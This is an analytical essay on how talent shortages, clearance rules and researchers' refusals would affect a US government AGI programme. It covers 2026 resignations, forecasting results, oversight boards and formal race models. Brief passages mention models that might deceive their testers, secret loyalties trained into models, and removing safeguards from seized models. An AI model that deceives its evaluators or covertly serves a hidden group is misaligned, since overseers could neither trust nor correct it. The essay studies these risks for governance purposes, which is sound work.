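At least four people publicly resigned over their employer's military work in 2026.

- Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware at OpenAI, left in March. She wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" but that the company had not taken enough time before agreeing to the deal (Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* (2026)).
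- Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, left after Google signed. He gave his reasons in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026).
- A Google director called the decision to leave "unavoidable" in June (Collins (2026), in *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*).
- Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer who had worked on electricity grids, left in October over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries (Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

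*Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the BBC spoke to several DeepMind employees who had resigned or were about to. If 200 people made up about 5% of DeepMind in 2024, the lab had about 4,000 staff, and even 20 resignations would be only 0.5% of them. Some people who left in 2026 may also have had other reasons. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes a lab with troubles unrelated to the Pentagon.

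There were also fewer signatures than in 2018. Alphabet had about 183,000 employees at the end of 2024, so the 600 people who wrote to Pichai were about 0.3% of the workforce, compared with nearly 5% for the Maven petition. Opposition was probably much more common among the people who build the models. If all 600 had worked at DeepMind, they would have been about 15% of its 4,000 staff. OpenAI had at least 3,000 employees by early 2026, so its 93 signatories by the end of February were at most about 3%.

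By contrast, when Zhang and colleagues asked researchers about autonomous weapons in 2019, 45% said they would sign a petition if their organisation worked on them, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. The comparison is inexact. Threatening to resign is much easier than resigning, and many of those surveyed were academics. They were also imagining that their own organisation had chosen to develop weapons, whereas Google was selling a general model that the military might use in one. The loss of unvested shares is another likely reason so few left.

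The most common form of refusal may be avoiding military work without telling anyone, which nobody counts. In the same survey, 55% said they would avoid working on such a project, and someone at a large company can often do that by joining another team. A state programme might have no other team to join, and an engineer who now quietly avoids military customers would then have to accept the work or leave.

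Researchers' willingness to take part would depend heavily on the form of the programme. If the government contracted with a lab, the lab's researchers would be part of the programme by default, and the events of 2026 suggest that most would stay. A new government laboratory would have to persuade each of them to resign from a company and apply. Someone with mild objections to military work might tolerate an employer's contract but would probably not leave a good job to do more military work. The low number of resignations is therefore a fairly good sign for a consortium but weak evidence about recruitment to a government laboratory.

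### Objections to the military and to government

Researchers who refuse military work may still accept other government work. In *The implicated scientist*, Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026) make one of the broadest cases for refusal. They argue that AI researchers contribute to weapons even when they do basic research with military money, because the funding brings universities and armed forces closer together and helps each use the other's knowledge and staff. They therefore advise researchers to avoid both military funding and collaboration. But the alternatives they recommend include government funding for civilian science, so they would presumably not object in principle to a civilian testing institute.

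Their argument also conflicts with the survey by Aiken and colleagues, in which many respondents were more willing to take part in a project if it was limited to basic research. A programme that recruited alignment researchers for "basic research" might attract some who would otherwise refuse, but it would lose their trust if the results were used in weapons.

Some civilian agencies provoke as much opposition as the armed forces. Turner began his campaign at Google in January 2026, after DHS officers killed at least two people, and he first wanted the company to stop selling cloud services to parts of that department. In a letter quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle*, technology workers demanded information about contracts with immigration agencies as well as rejection of the Pentagon's requests. Moving a programme from the Pentagon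 to a civilian department would therefore help only if researchers trusted that department, and a change of administration could quickly alter that trust.

Other researchers want to do defence work. In the survey by Aiken and colleagues, interesting problems were the most popular reason for working on a Pentagon project, and many respondents wrote about protecting the country. Of those already positive about such work, 40% said a greater foreign threat would make them more willing, compared with 9% of those who felt negative. An international crisis could therefore help a state programme recruit researchers who already favour defence work without winning over many of the others. Respondents who had worked on a defence project were also more positive than those who had not, although they may have taken the work because they already approved of it.

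### Whether safety researchers refuse more often

Refusals are more dangerous if the researchers most worried about AI are also the most likely to refuse, because a programme then loses a larger share of its alignment researchers than of its engineers. Suppose that a lab employs 900 engineers and 100 alignment researchers. If 10% of each group refuse, the programme gets 810 engineers and 90 alignment researchers, which is the same ratio of nine to one. If 40% of the alignment researchers refuse and the engineers' rate stays at 10%, the programme gets only 60 alignment researchers, and the ratio rises to 13.5 to one. The effect on overall risk depends partly on how much the loss of staff slows the engineering.

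This is plausible, since many people go into alignment because they worry about what powerful AI could do, and a secret government project racing a rival country is close to what many of them fear. But the same worry could lead them to join. A researcher who thought the programme would go ahead anyway might decide it was the most important place to work. Of the respondents whom Aiken and colleagues asked about the benefits of Pentagon work, just under half chose the chance to influence the department, and about 40% said a stronger commitment to safety would make them more willing to do such work.

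The companies' behaviour gives the idea some support. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI largely over safety, was the only major lab to refuse the Pentagon's terms. But its objection was narrow, as it had supplied the military with Claude for classified work and was willing to continue under two conditions. Because Anthropic refused, its own researchers did not have to choose between their jobs and their principles, so the resignations of 2026 reveal very little about one of the largest groups of safety-minded researchers in the industry.

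Among individuals, Turner is the clearest case of a safety researcher who refused. One of his reasons was Google's contract, which he said gave the company no veto over how the government used the models and committed it to changing their safety filters on request (Fortune (2026)). Alignment researchers may well object more than other staff to a contract that lets a customer loosen the safeguards. They make up one of the four people listed above, but far less than a quarter of the staff at any frontier lab. However, this is a single case, and people who publish long essays about their resignation are easier to find than people who leave quietly.

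Turner's account also contains some of the best evidence against widespread refusal. For months he asked senior people with reputations for caring about AI ethics and safety to help him stop the deal, and "nearly all declined", he wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. He complained that people who had signed the 2018 pledge stayed at Google after it accepted the Pentagon's terms. Dean later left, but Turner noted that no public information linked his departure to the deal. Declining to join a colleague's campaign is weaker evidence of willingness than agreeing to do military work, but it suggests that concern about safety often does not lead to refusal.

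Liguori's case supports the same conclusion for a different reason. She was an engineer who objected mainly to helping armed forces kill people, although she also thought the race to deploy AI agents was a terrible idea. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia likewise base their argument on the victims of war and do not discuss loss of control over AI. If most refusals stem from objections to killing and surveillance, engineers could refuse military work at about the same rate as alignment researchers.

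Some researchers outside alignment teams also fear AI itself. A researcher named Coxon, who had spent three years working on pre-training at OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning that drew more than 100 million views (The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026)). Researchers like Coxon know how to build frontier models. If they refused to help a government race ahead, its programme would lose engineering skill as well as alignment expertise, even if it promised never to make weapons.

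In a public survey by Jungherr and colleagues, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The researchers suggest that some of these people see military AI as a strategic necessity. Members of the public may mean something quite different by "risk" than alignment researchers do, but the result is a reason not to assume that worry about AI goes together with opposition to the military.

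Safety researchers such as Christiano and Irving have been willing to work for governments, but they joined civilian testing bodies, where neither had to build a more powerful system or help an army use one.

Zhang and colleagues may already have the data for a better test. They asked respondents about military work and whether AI safety should be a higher priority, and 68% said it should. They compared views on safety with support for reviewing research before publication, but did not publish the same comparison for military work. They promised respondents privacy, so they cannot release individual answers, but they could run the comparison themselves if enough people answered both questions. However, "AI safety" in 2019 covered much more than alignment, and the answers would be seven years old.

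## Forecasts and expert interviews on how a state programme would be staffed

Pay, clearance rules and researchers' objections could weaken a state programme, but how much depends on who employs the people building the system. In 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy made the most careful attempt to predict who that employer would be, at a three-hour online workshop that Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*.

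### The forecasting workshop

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part. The policy experts had experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and the public-sector divisions of two major AI companies. One of the eleven participants was an expert on the technical side of AI development.

The organisers asked participants to imagine that someone in the United States builds the world's first "AIR-10" by the end of 2035, and to estimate the probability that a government-led project would build and acquire it. AIR-10 is an AI system that makes the best research teams working on algorithms and new model designs ten times as fast. In principle, researchers could test for it by giving some teams ten weeks without any AI made after 2022 and others one week with the new system. Judges would compare the results without knowing which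 teams had produced them.

The forecasts followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each participant made a private estimate and gave reasons. Participants then read each other's pseudonymous answers, looked at data on 35 earlier American technologies, discussed their disagreements and made a final estimate. The organisers averaged the final estimates without asking anyone to agree.

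On average, participants put the chance of a government-led project at 34%. The policy experts gave higher estimates than the forecasters (40% against 28%). Everyone was very unsure. Participants also gave a range that they were 90% confident would contain the answer of an ideal, fully informed forecaster, and the average range was 11% to 61%. They then divided their estimates among the five forms a programme could take.

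| Form | Average probability | Participants' points about staff |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | 14% | Draws on expertise across the industry, but rival companies may work together badly |
| Single contractor | 9% | Could hire talent from the companies that were not chosen |
| Government laboratory | 4% | Starts far behind the companies, especially in talent |
| Nationalised company | 4% | Many employees might resign in protest |
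| Company compelled by law | 3% | Employees might move to another company or a foreign competitor |

Participants estimated a 46% chance that, if a government-led project built the first AIR-10, the military or an intelligence agency would control it.

Other methods produce very different estimates for the main question. The government had led 78% of the very expensive projects in the historical data but only 23% of the notable AI developments, and weighting all five technology categories equally gives 59%. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the figure for a similar question was 13%. Most participants raised their estimates slightly after seeing the historical data, and the discussion changed few minds. The IDEA protocol is also too new for anyone to have checked its accuracy over a decade. The participants' reasons are therefore probably more useful than their percentages.

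### How the talent gap affects the choice of form

Four participants doubted that a government laboratory could reach AIR-10 first, because such laboratories were far behind in computing power and talent. Four expected the government to choose a consortium so that it could use the expertise of several companies. Four thought the government would probably leave the private sector in the lead, partly because the government lacked expertise.

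If they are right, the talent gap partly determines the form of the programme. A government that knows it lacks experts will tend to avoid forms that require it to supply them, so the worst shortages of builders are among the less likely ones. A crisis could override this preference. Five participants said legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, and one thought a sudden disaster could lead to nationalisation.

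Anderson-Samways and Delaney concluded that a government that wanted AIR-10 within a few years would almost certainly have to rely heavily on private-sector talent. It could build up its own staff only if the technology arrived later.

One participant suggested a drastic workaround, banning AGI research at private companies and hiring the people who lost their jobs. This would largely remove the competition over pay, but it would not make foreign researchers eligible for clearances, and some researchers might go abroad or leave the field.

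### When the shortage reaches the builders

The consortium, the single contractor and the compelled company make up 26 of the 34 percentage points. In all three, company employees would do most or all of the building, although a consortium could include government laboratories. So if there is a state programme, the odds are roughly three to one that most of its engineers and alignment researchers will remain company employees. The shortage would then be mainly among the officials who make the decisions.

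A programme in any of the five forms could still run short of builders if the government classified the work. One participant warned that military or intelligence control might exclude foreign nationals, which would be a serious loss because many of them work at the leading labs. Multiplying 34% by 46% gives a chance of about 16% that the first AIR-10 comes from a programme under such control, twice the combined probability that it comes from a government laboratory or a nationalised company. By these estimates, secrecy is more likely than government employment to cause a shortage of builders, although the two could occur together. Civilian control would not guarantee open work either, since the Department of Energy is a civilian agency and runs the nuclear weapons laboratories.

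The risk that nationalisation would cause resignations is harder to judge, because only one participant raised it. The protests of 2026 led to few departures, but the employees who protested kept their employer, colleagues and shares, all of which they could lose under nationalisation.

The government could also acquire a finished model. Three participants thought this was more likely than a programme that controlled the training, and two said that any nationalisation would probably come after a training run had produced impressive results. The workshop's headline figure of 34% excludes such cases, but they could still leave the government using a very powerful system without the people who trained it. The figure therefore understates how often officials might have to make decisions about a frontier model they do not understand.

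### Whether researchers would join

Aschenbrenner is much more confident than the workshop participants that the state will take over. In Situational Awareness, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading labs would merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) into a national effort and that a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the relationship might resemble the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so the researchers need not become government employees.

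His reason is security, because he thinks no private company could protect its models from a determined Chinese effort to steal them. He expects researchers to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and less freedom to leave, and he describes joining as a duty to the free world. He argues that a sufficiently frightening demonstration of AI would change attitudes as quickly as the coronavirus did in the spring of 2020, when the American government ignored the virus for weeks and then spent trillions of dollars.

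Fear might well persuade many researchers to join, but it would not remove the other obstacles. If a third of a 300-person team were ineligible for clearances, the programme would begin with 200, and the losses could be worse in specialities that only a few people have mastered. Conditions at the secure site would also discourage people who could find well-paid work elsewhere. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on a small group with extensive tacit knowledge, so it is more vulnerable to refusals than a programme that could replace its staff.

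Hadshar and Davidson dispute the prediction of a takeover in an appendix to *Should there be just one western AGI project?* They agree that the government will want to be heavily involved, but point out that it could do this through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies. Rising costs might reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Events up to December 2026 fit their view better, since the US government has signed contracts with many labs and merged none, though Aschenbrenner's deadline has not yet passed.

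He wrote that he was not sure a government project would handle the dangers well, but that leaving them to start-ups seemed worse. He also wanted the government to begin a couple of years early, partly so that key officials could learn the subject. This is a good argument for training officials now, whether or not the state ever takes over.

### Expert supervision inside a programme

Hastings-Woodhouse considered how to make such a project safe if it went ahead, and took no position on whether it should. She based her proposals on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The interviews are therefore useful for identifying what could go wrong and how to prevent it, but they do not show how widely experts hold these opinions.

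Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the government's usual overseers are unlikely to have the technical knowledge to test an AGI project's safety work. These are the inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct in federal agencies, and Congress's Government Accountability Office. She notes that people who understand both AI and auditing are rare, and therefore proposes a specialised audit team to look for ways the project's alignment methods could fail. A separate group would estimate the probability of catastrophe before each major step. She would also give each line of alignment research its own team, because nobody knows which will succeed.

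These divisions make sense because people who want to train the next model may underestimate its risks, so someone else should estimate them. But the builders, the auditors, the risk estimators and the board would all need people with alignment expertise, which is scarce, and each division added to make the organisation safer would increase the number of experts required. Every expert who moved to the audit team would also leave one fewer looking for faults in the model.

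A board need not be large. One of Hastings-Woodhouse's models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has at most five members. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. Five AI experts would be much easier to find than 300, but they would still depend on others for information. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has five commissioners, but nearly 3,000 employees help them oversee 54 nuclear power plants.

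Choosing the five board members would be contentious. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a good publication record in machine learning doesn't prove that someone can assess catastrophic risks. She cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the study of these risks. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how the experts saw the risk. A board chosen for its knowledge of catastrophic risk might therefore lean towards one side of an unresolved dispute. A president who disliked its likely conclusions could call it biased and appoint a different kind of expert.

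She would recruit from the government's own testing centre and from independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, since the project might already have absorbed most of the labs' staff. To reduce the clearance problem, she suggests that researchers developing methods to verify international AI agreements could work outside the secret core, with less demanding clearances and possibly with foreign partners.

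Hastings-Woodhouse argues that a single project could set limits on dangerous capabilities without the risk that a less careful American company would ignore them, and sees this as a major advantage. Hadshar and Davidson counter that pausing at the crucial moment could be politically harder, even with a larger lead, if the government had created the project to beat China. They also ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks and balances. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board created by Congress, which would be harder to ignore than an advisory panel. But Congress could enforce its authority only if someone with enough expertise could find out that the project had disobeyed.

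### Experts outside the programme

Several competing labs provide some of this scrutiny, because each employs people with the skill to examine a rival's system and a commercial reason to expose its faults. A merger would leave fewer such people outside the project. Hadshar and Davidson worry in particular about secret loyalties, in which someone secretly trains a model to serve a person or group. They also expect more bureaucracy, so a single project could be both slower and harder to check.

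But labs keep their strongest models private for a time, and competitors' experts have no right to inspect them. The main alternative to a merger, a group of well-regulated companies, would also need expert officials, who would have to follow several labs instead of one. Hadshar and Davidson largely accept this, saying that good regulation is hard and that both a good single project and a good system of several projects depend on the government doing its job well. Their objection about concentrated power still stands, but keeping the labs separate does not solve the shortage of expert officials.

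Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, is more concerned with secrecy. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario he co-wrote, predicted that by 2027 the US government would be in a close partnership with the leading developer and would control key decisions about training and use. In a separate essay that year against developing AGI in secret, he argued that secrecy would leave a small number of insiders to judge the dangers. This applies to a secretive company as much as to a state programme. Members of a small group that works together may share blind spots, and their careers may depend on the project continuing.

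Aschenbrenner's case for security is the most serious reply. He argues that if China stole a model's weights, the American developers' precautions would no longer matter, because the world would depend on the thieves' precautions. A partial compromise would be to keep the model secret from the public but give selected outside experts full access. This would help with the problem Kokotajlo raises to the extent that the experts were independent and could warn someone with the power to act.

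### AI systems in place of scarce researchers

A programme short of people might be able to use AI for some of the research. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on models, computing power and staff, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

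The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes it about two thirds faster.

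That is a large contribution from software, although probably still far short of AIR-10's tenfold speed-up of research teams. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other labs are included. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the trend continues, AIR-10 could arrive before a new government laboratory had hired its staff, which makes it even more likely that a programme would depend on the companies.

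AI helps more with some kinds of work than with others. Companies can use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from automatically scored attempts, to make models better at programming and mathematics because a computer can check the answers. A choice of research direction is much harder to score. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, reports METR's results on a broader set of tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

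Designing evaluations is one of the main skills a state programme would lack. AI may be much more useful for other alignment work that has a clearer measure of success, such as searching for inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards. Deciding whether all the results together justify going ahead is closer to the tasks on which the models did badly. The models may improve at those too, but for now AI seems likely to relieve a shortage of engineers before a shortage of people who can judge safety.

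The argument that an inexpert programme would be slower and therefore safer is weaker if AI does much of the engineering. The programme could then recover much of its speed while its officials and evaluators remained inexperienced. It would become more likely to build a dangerous system by a given date before the chance that such a system would cause a catastrophe if built had fallen much.

### Access to the best models

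Research labour done by AI is also unevenly distributed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that the companies have unreleased models stronger than the public ones and estimates that they run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do. Employers of the best human researchers therefore tend to have the best AI systems for research too.

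A consortium or a contractor would have these models from the start. A new government laboratory would have to buy access or obtain it by law, and would probably begin with the versions that companies sell to everyone. It would then be behind in both human and AI labour. The government could afford to catch up in computing power, but it would still need a company to hand over its strongest model and people who knew where that model was unreliable.

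### Checking the work of AI researchers

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of the skill officials would need. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The reviewers found that Anthropic had relied on a small and imprecise staff survey, counted a missing answer as a negative one, and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. They judged this evidence inadequate but agreed with the conclusion, because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields.

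An official who trusted Anthropic's argument would have reached the right conclusion for bad reasons, while one who rejected the conclusion because of the argument's errors would probably have been wrong. Assessing a safety argument involves both finding its mistakes and judging whether its conclusion holds despite them. The reviewers could do both because they had other evidence and knew how to weigh it.

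The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was less reassuring. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for accelerated research. These outside experts also had access to private data.

Few other people can check METR's conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about acceleration. Anthropic said the evidence could help other developers. METR added that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. This is close to the situation Kokotajlo fears, even though Anthropic is a private company that invited the scrutiny. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress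 to subpoena the company. That could give legislators the missing documents, but they would still need experts to interpret them.

Relying on public summaries would be risky. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which summarises an Associated Press story, says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, but omits that the estimate concerns well-defined tasks. For someone deciding whether AI can replace a safety expert, that is the most important qualification.

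Officials could use AI to help with the checking. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that the risk estimators might use the project's own models to make forecasts, if the board approves. But if a model may be deceptive, its forecasts about its own safety are worth little, and a copy of the same model may share its faults. A model from another company would be a better check. This is another disadvantage of merging all the labs, because officials might no longer have an independent system of similar ability.

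AI could reduce the number of people needed to build a system but increase the number needed to supervise it, since human reviewers would have more to do as research accelerated. Hastings-Woodhouse estimates that a thirtyfold acceleration could require at least thirty times as many hours of human review. If review hours grew in proportion to the pace of research, a programme that needed 20 expert reviewers at the old pace would need 40 at the doubled pace METR found, 200 at a tenfold pace and 600 at a thirtyfold one.

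Hastings-Woodhouse would put a hard limit on how much internal models may speed up research. Otherwise, the programme could keep accelerating while each reviewer had less and less time to find a fault. The limit would make the programme wait for people to check its work when there were too few reviewers.

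## Theory: when an inexpert programme is slower, more dangerous or both

Waiting for reviewers makes a programme slower but safer, whereas a lack of experts may slow it without making it any safer, because some of the missing experts would have made the system safe. Simple arithmetic can show when the lost speed outweighs the lost safety, and mathematical models of technology races can show how rivals' reactions change the answer.

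### The break-even condition

A programme's risk by a given date is the chance that it builds a dangerous system (*r*) times the chance that the system then fails badly (*f*). A lack of talent lowers *r* and raises *f*, just as low competence in other public services can cause both delays and errors.

Write *r*₁ and *f*₁ for an expert programme and *r*₂ and *f*₂ for an inexpert one. The inexpert programme has the lower risk if *r*₂ × *f*₂ < *r*₁ × *f*₁, which is the same as:

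*r*₁ / *r*₂ > *f*₂ / *f*₁

In other words, the shortage must cut *r* by a larger factor than it raises *f*. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Programme | *r* | *f* | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Inexpert and half as likely to get there | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Inexpert and a third as likely to get there | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Inexpert, with a model acquired from someone else | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |

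Here the shortage multiplies *f* by 2.5, so the risk falls only if *r* drops below 0.24.

The condition is harder to meet if experts are very good at safety. If experts could reduce *f* to 0.01 and an inexpert programme could reduce it only to 0.1, the inexpert programme would have to be less than a tenth as likely to build a dangerous system. But if nobody knows how to make such systems safe, *f* might be 0.8 with experts and 0.9 without them, and almost any delay would lower the risk. Someone who thinks alignment research has achieved little therefore has more reason to welcome a slow programme than someone who thinks it works.

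The answer also depends on the date. If the figures in the table are for the next ten years and each programme has a constant annual chance of success, then by year 17 *r* would be 0.79 for the expert programme and 0.32 for the slower of the two inexpert ones, and both would have a risk of about 16%. By year 30, this inexpert programme would be more dangerous than the expert one, with a risk of 24% against 19%. To stay safer indefinitely, it would have to use the extra time to reduce *f* from 0.5 to below 0.2.

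Time could help in several ways. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rapid development leaves less room for caution and for society to adapt. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that companies may delay deploying AI to learn from their rivals' experience. A slow state programme could learn from the labs in the same way, but they publish little about their failures, and a programme needs some expertise to use what they do publish.

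### Models acquired without their makers

An inexpert programme may be slower because a programme that cannot make a system safe probably also struggles to build one. This reason no longer applies if the programme buys, seizes or steals a finished model. In the last row of the table, *r* therefore returns to 0.6 while *f* stays at 0.5, and the risk is two and a half times that of the expert programme.

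Software is unusually easy to acquire by theft. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) repeats a point from earlier work on national security, that a thief who steals a cyberweapon's code has the weapon itself, whereas one who steals the design of a physical weapon still needs materials and factories. Model weights are similar to code, except that running them takes a lot of computing power. By contrast, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to build reactors and train people to run them, and in doing so it gained some of the Americans' skill.

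Even a small chance that a slow programme acquires a model can cancel the benefit of delay. Suppose the slow programme with a risk of 0.10 has a chance *a* of acquiring a model that raises its *r* from 0.2 to 0.6. Its average risk is then 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.4*a*), or 0.10 + 0.20*a*, which exceeds the expert programme's 0.12 when *a* is greater than 10%.

An acquired model may have a lower *f* than one the programme trained itself, because the lab's alignment work comes with the weights. If officials used the model exactly as the lab had intended, *f* might stay close to the lab's 0.2. It would rise as they retrained the model, removed its safeguards or connected it to systems the lab had never tested. A government that had seized a model would probably want to do all three.

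### Uneven shortages

The two kinds of staff affect different parts of the formula. Suppose that *r* is proportional to the number of engineers and *f* is inversely proportional to the number of safety staff. If a programme has a fraction *x* of the engineers it needs and a fraction *y* of the safety staff, its risk is:

(0.6*x*) × (0.2 / *y*) = 0.12 × *x* / *y*

Under this assumption, a shortage that cuts engineers and safety staff by the same proportion doesn't change the risk. A programme with 80% of its engineers and 40% of its safety staff has twice the risk of a fully staffed one, and a programme with the opposite shortage has half the risk. The real relationship between staffing and risk is less exact, but the formula shows why it matters if safety researchers refuse state work more often than engineers do, or if AI makes up for missing engineers but not for missing safety staff.

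*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives a more careful version of the same idea. In its model, a developer divides its computing power between performance and safety. Performance is *p* = *B* × *X*ₚ^β, where *X*ₚ is the computing power used for performance and *B* is the developer's skill at turning it into results. Safety is *s* = *A* × *X*ₛ^α / *p*^θ, where *X*ₛ is the computing power used for safety and *A* is the developer's skill at safety. The exponents α and β set how quickly safety and performance improve as each gets more computing power, and θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. The value of *s* is the odds of avoiding disaster, so *s* = 4 means odds of four to one, or a 20% chance of disaster.

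Suppose a talent shortage halves both *A* and *B* while spending stays the same. This multiplies the odds of safety by 0.5 / 0.5^θ. If θ is 1, the two losses cancel out. If θ is 2, the weaker system is so much easier to control that the odds double to eight to one, and the chance of disaster falls to 11%. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall to 2.8 to one and the chance of disaster rises to 26%. But if the programme acquires its performance from outside, only *A* is lower, and the chance of disaster rises to 33% whatever the value of θ.

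Much therefore depends on whether the difficulty of making a system safe grows faster than its capability, and nobody knows this for the systems a state programme would build. Jensen and colleagues had some evidence that safety on a few benchmarks improves with computing power, but such benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a much more capable model would deceive its testers.

### A rival that finishes first

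Delay can also let another developer build the system. Suppose that whoever finishes first prevents anyone else from finishing, and let *h* be the chance that, if the state programme does not finish, another developer does and its system fails badly. Total risk is then *r* × *f* + (1 − *r*) × *h*.

This is 0.12 + 0.4*h* for the expert programme and 0.10 + 0.8*h* for the slow inexpert one, so the slow programme is safer only if *h* is below 0.05. If the rival had an even chance of finishing and was as careful as the expert programme, *h* would be 0.10, and the totals would be 16% with the expert programme and 18% with the slow one.

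This calculation favours delay if the rival is very careful and counts against it if the rival is reckless. People who distrust the Chinese government more than American companies may therefore judge the same programme differently depending on whom they expect to win. If finishing first did not stop others, the rival's risk would exist either way, and the original break-even condition would again be a fair guide.

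### Racing to the Precipice

The calculation above also treats the rival's carefulness as fixed, whereas a real competitor might take more risks if the state programme were close behind it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the model that most later work builds on. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the system first. That system succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

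A team receives 1 if its own system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's system succeeds, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 each considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

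Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let Δ be the leader's advantage. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the weaker team can overtake it by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. It would then receive about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*) × *s* if it let the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile if:

*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, or *s* > Δ / *e*

So the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ / *e* without giving the weaker team a reason to overtake it. If its advantage is at least as large as the enmity, it can be completely safe. Otherwise it has to give up some safety, and the weaker team chooses an even lower level, (1 − *e*) × Δ / *e*.

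| Enmity | Leader's advantage | Leader's safety | Weaker team's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0% |

The weaker team never wins in this equilibrium, so its own carelessness never causes a disaster. The weaker team still does harm, because the leader takes more risks to avoid being overtaken.

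Losing talent could therefore make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on where the programme started. Suppose that enmity is 0.5, a foreign rival has a capability of 0.5 and a state programme has 0.9. The programme leads by 0.4 and can choose a safety level of 0.8, for a 20% chance of disaster. If clearance rules reduce its capability by 0.2, its lead halves and the chance of disaster rises to 60%. If they reduce it by 0.6 instead, the programme falls 0.2 behind and the chance is still 60%, but the rival now builds the system. The chance falls back to 20% only once the programme has lost 0.8, which puts the rival 0.4 ahead. In this example, a moderate shortage of talent in a leading programme is the most dangerous, because it makes the race close.

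The number of competitors also affects the risk. If enmity is 1, capabilities range from 0 to 1 and no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. A state programme would reduce the number of teams if it merged several labs, and increase it if it ran alongside the existing ones.

### Luck and information

Armstrong and colleagues found, to their surprise, that information can make a race more dangerous. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities that range from 0 to 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows only its own capability chooses safety in proportion to it, up to complete safety, so the weaker team takes fewer precautions even though it does not know that it is behind.

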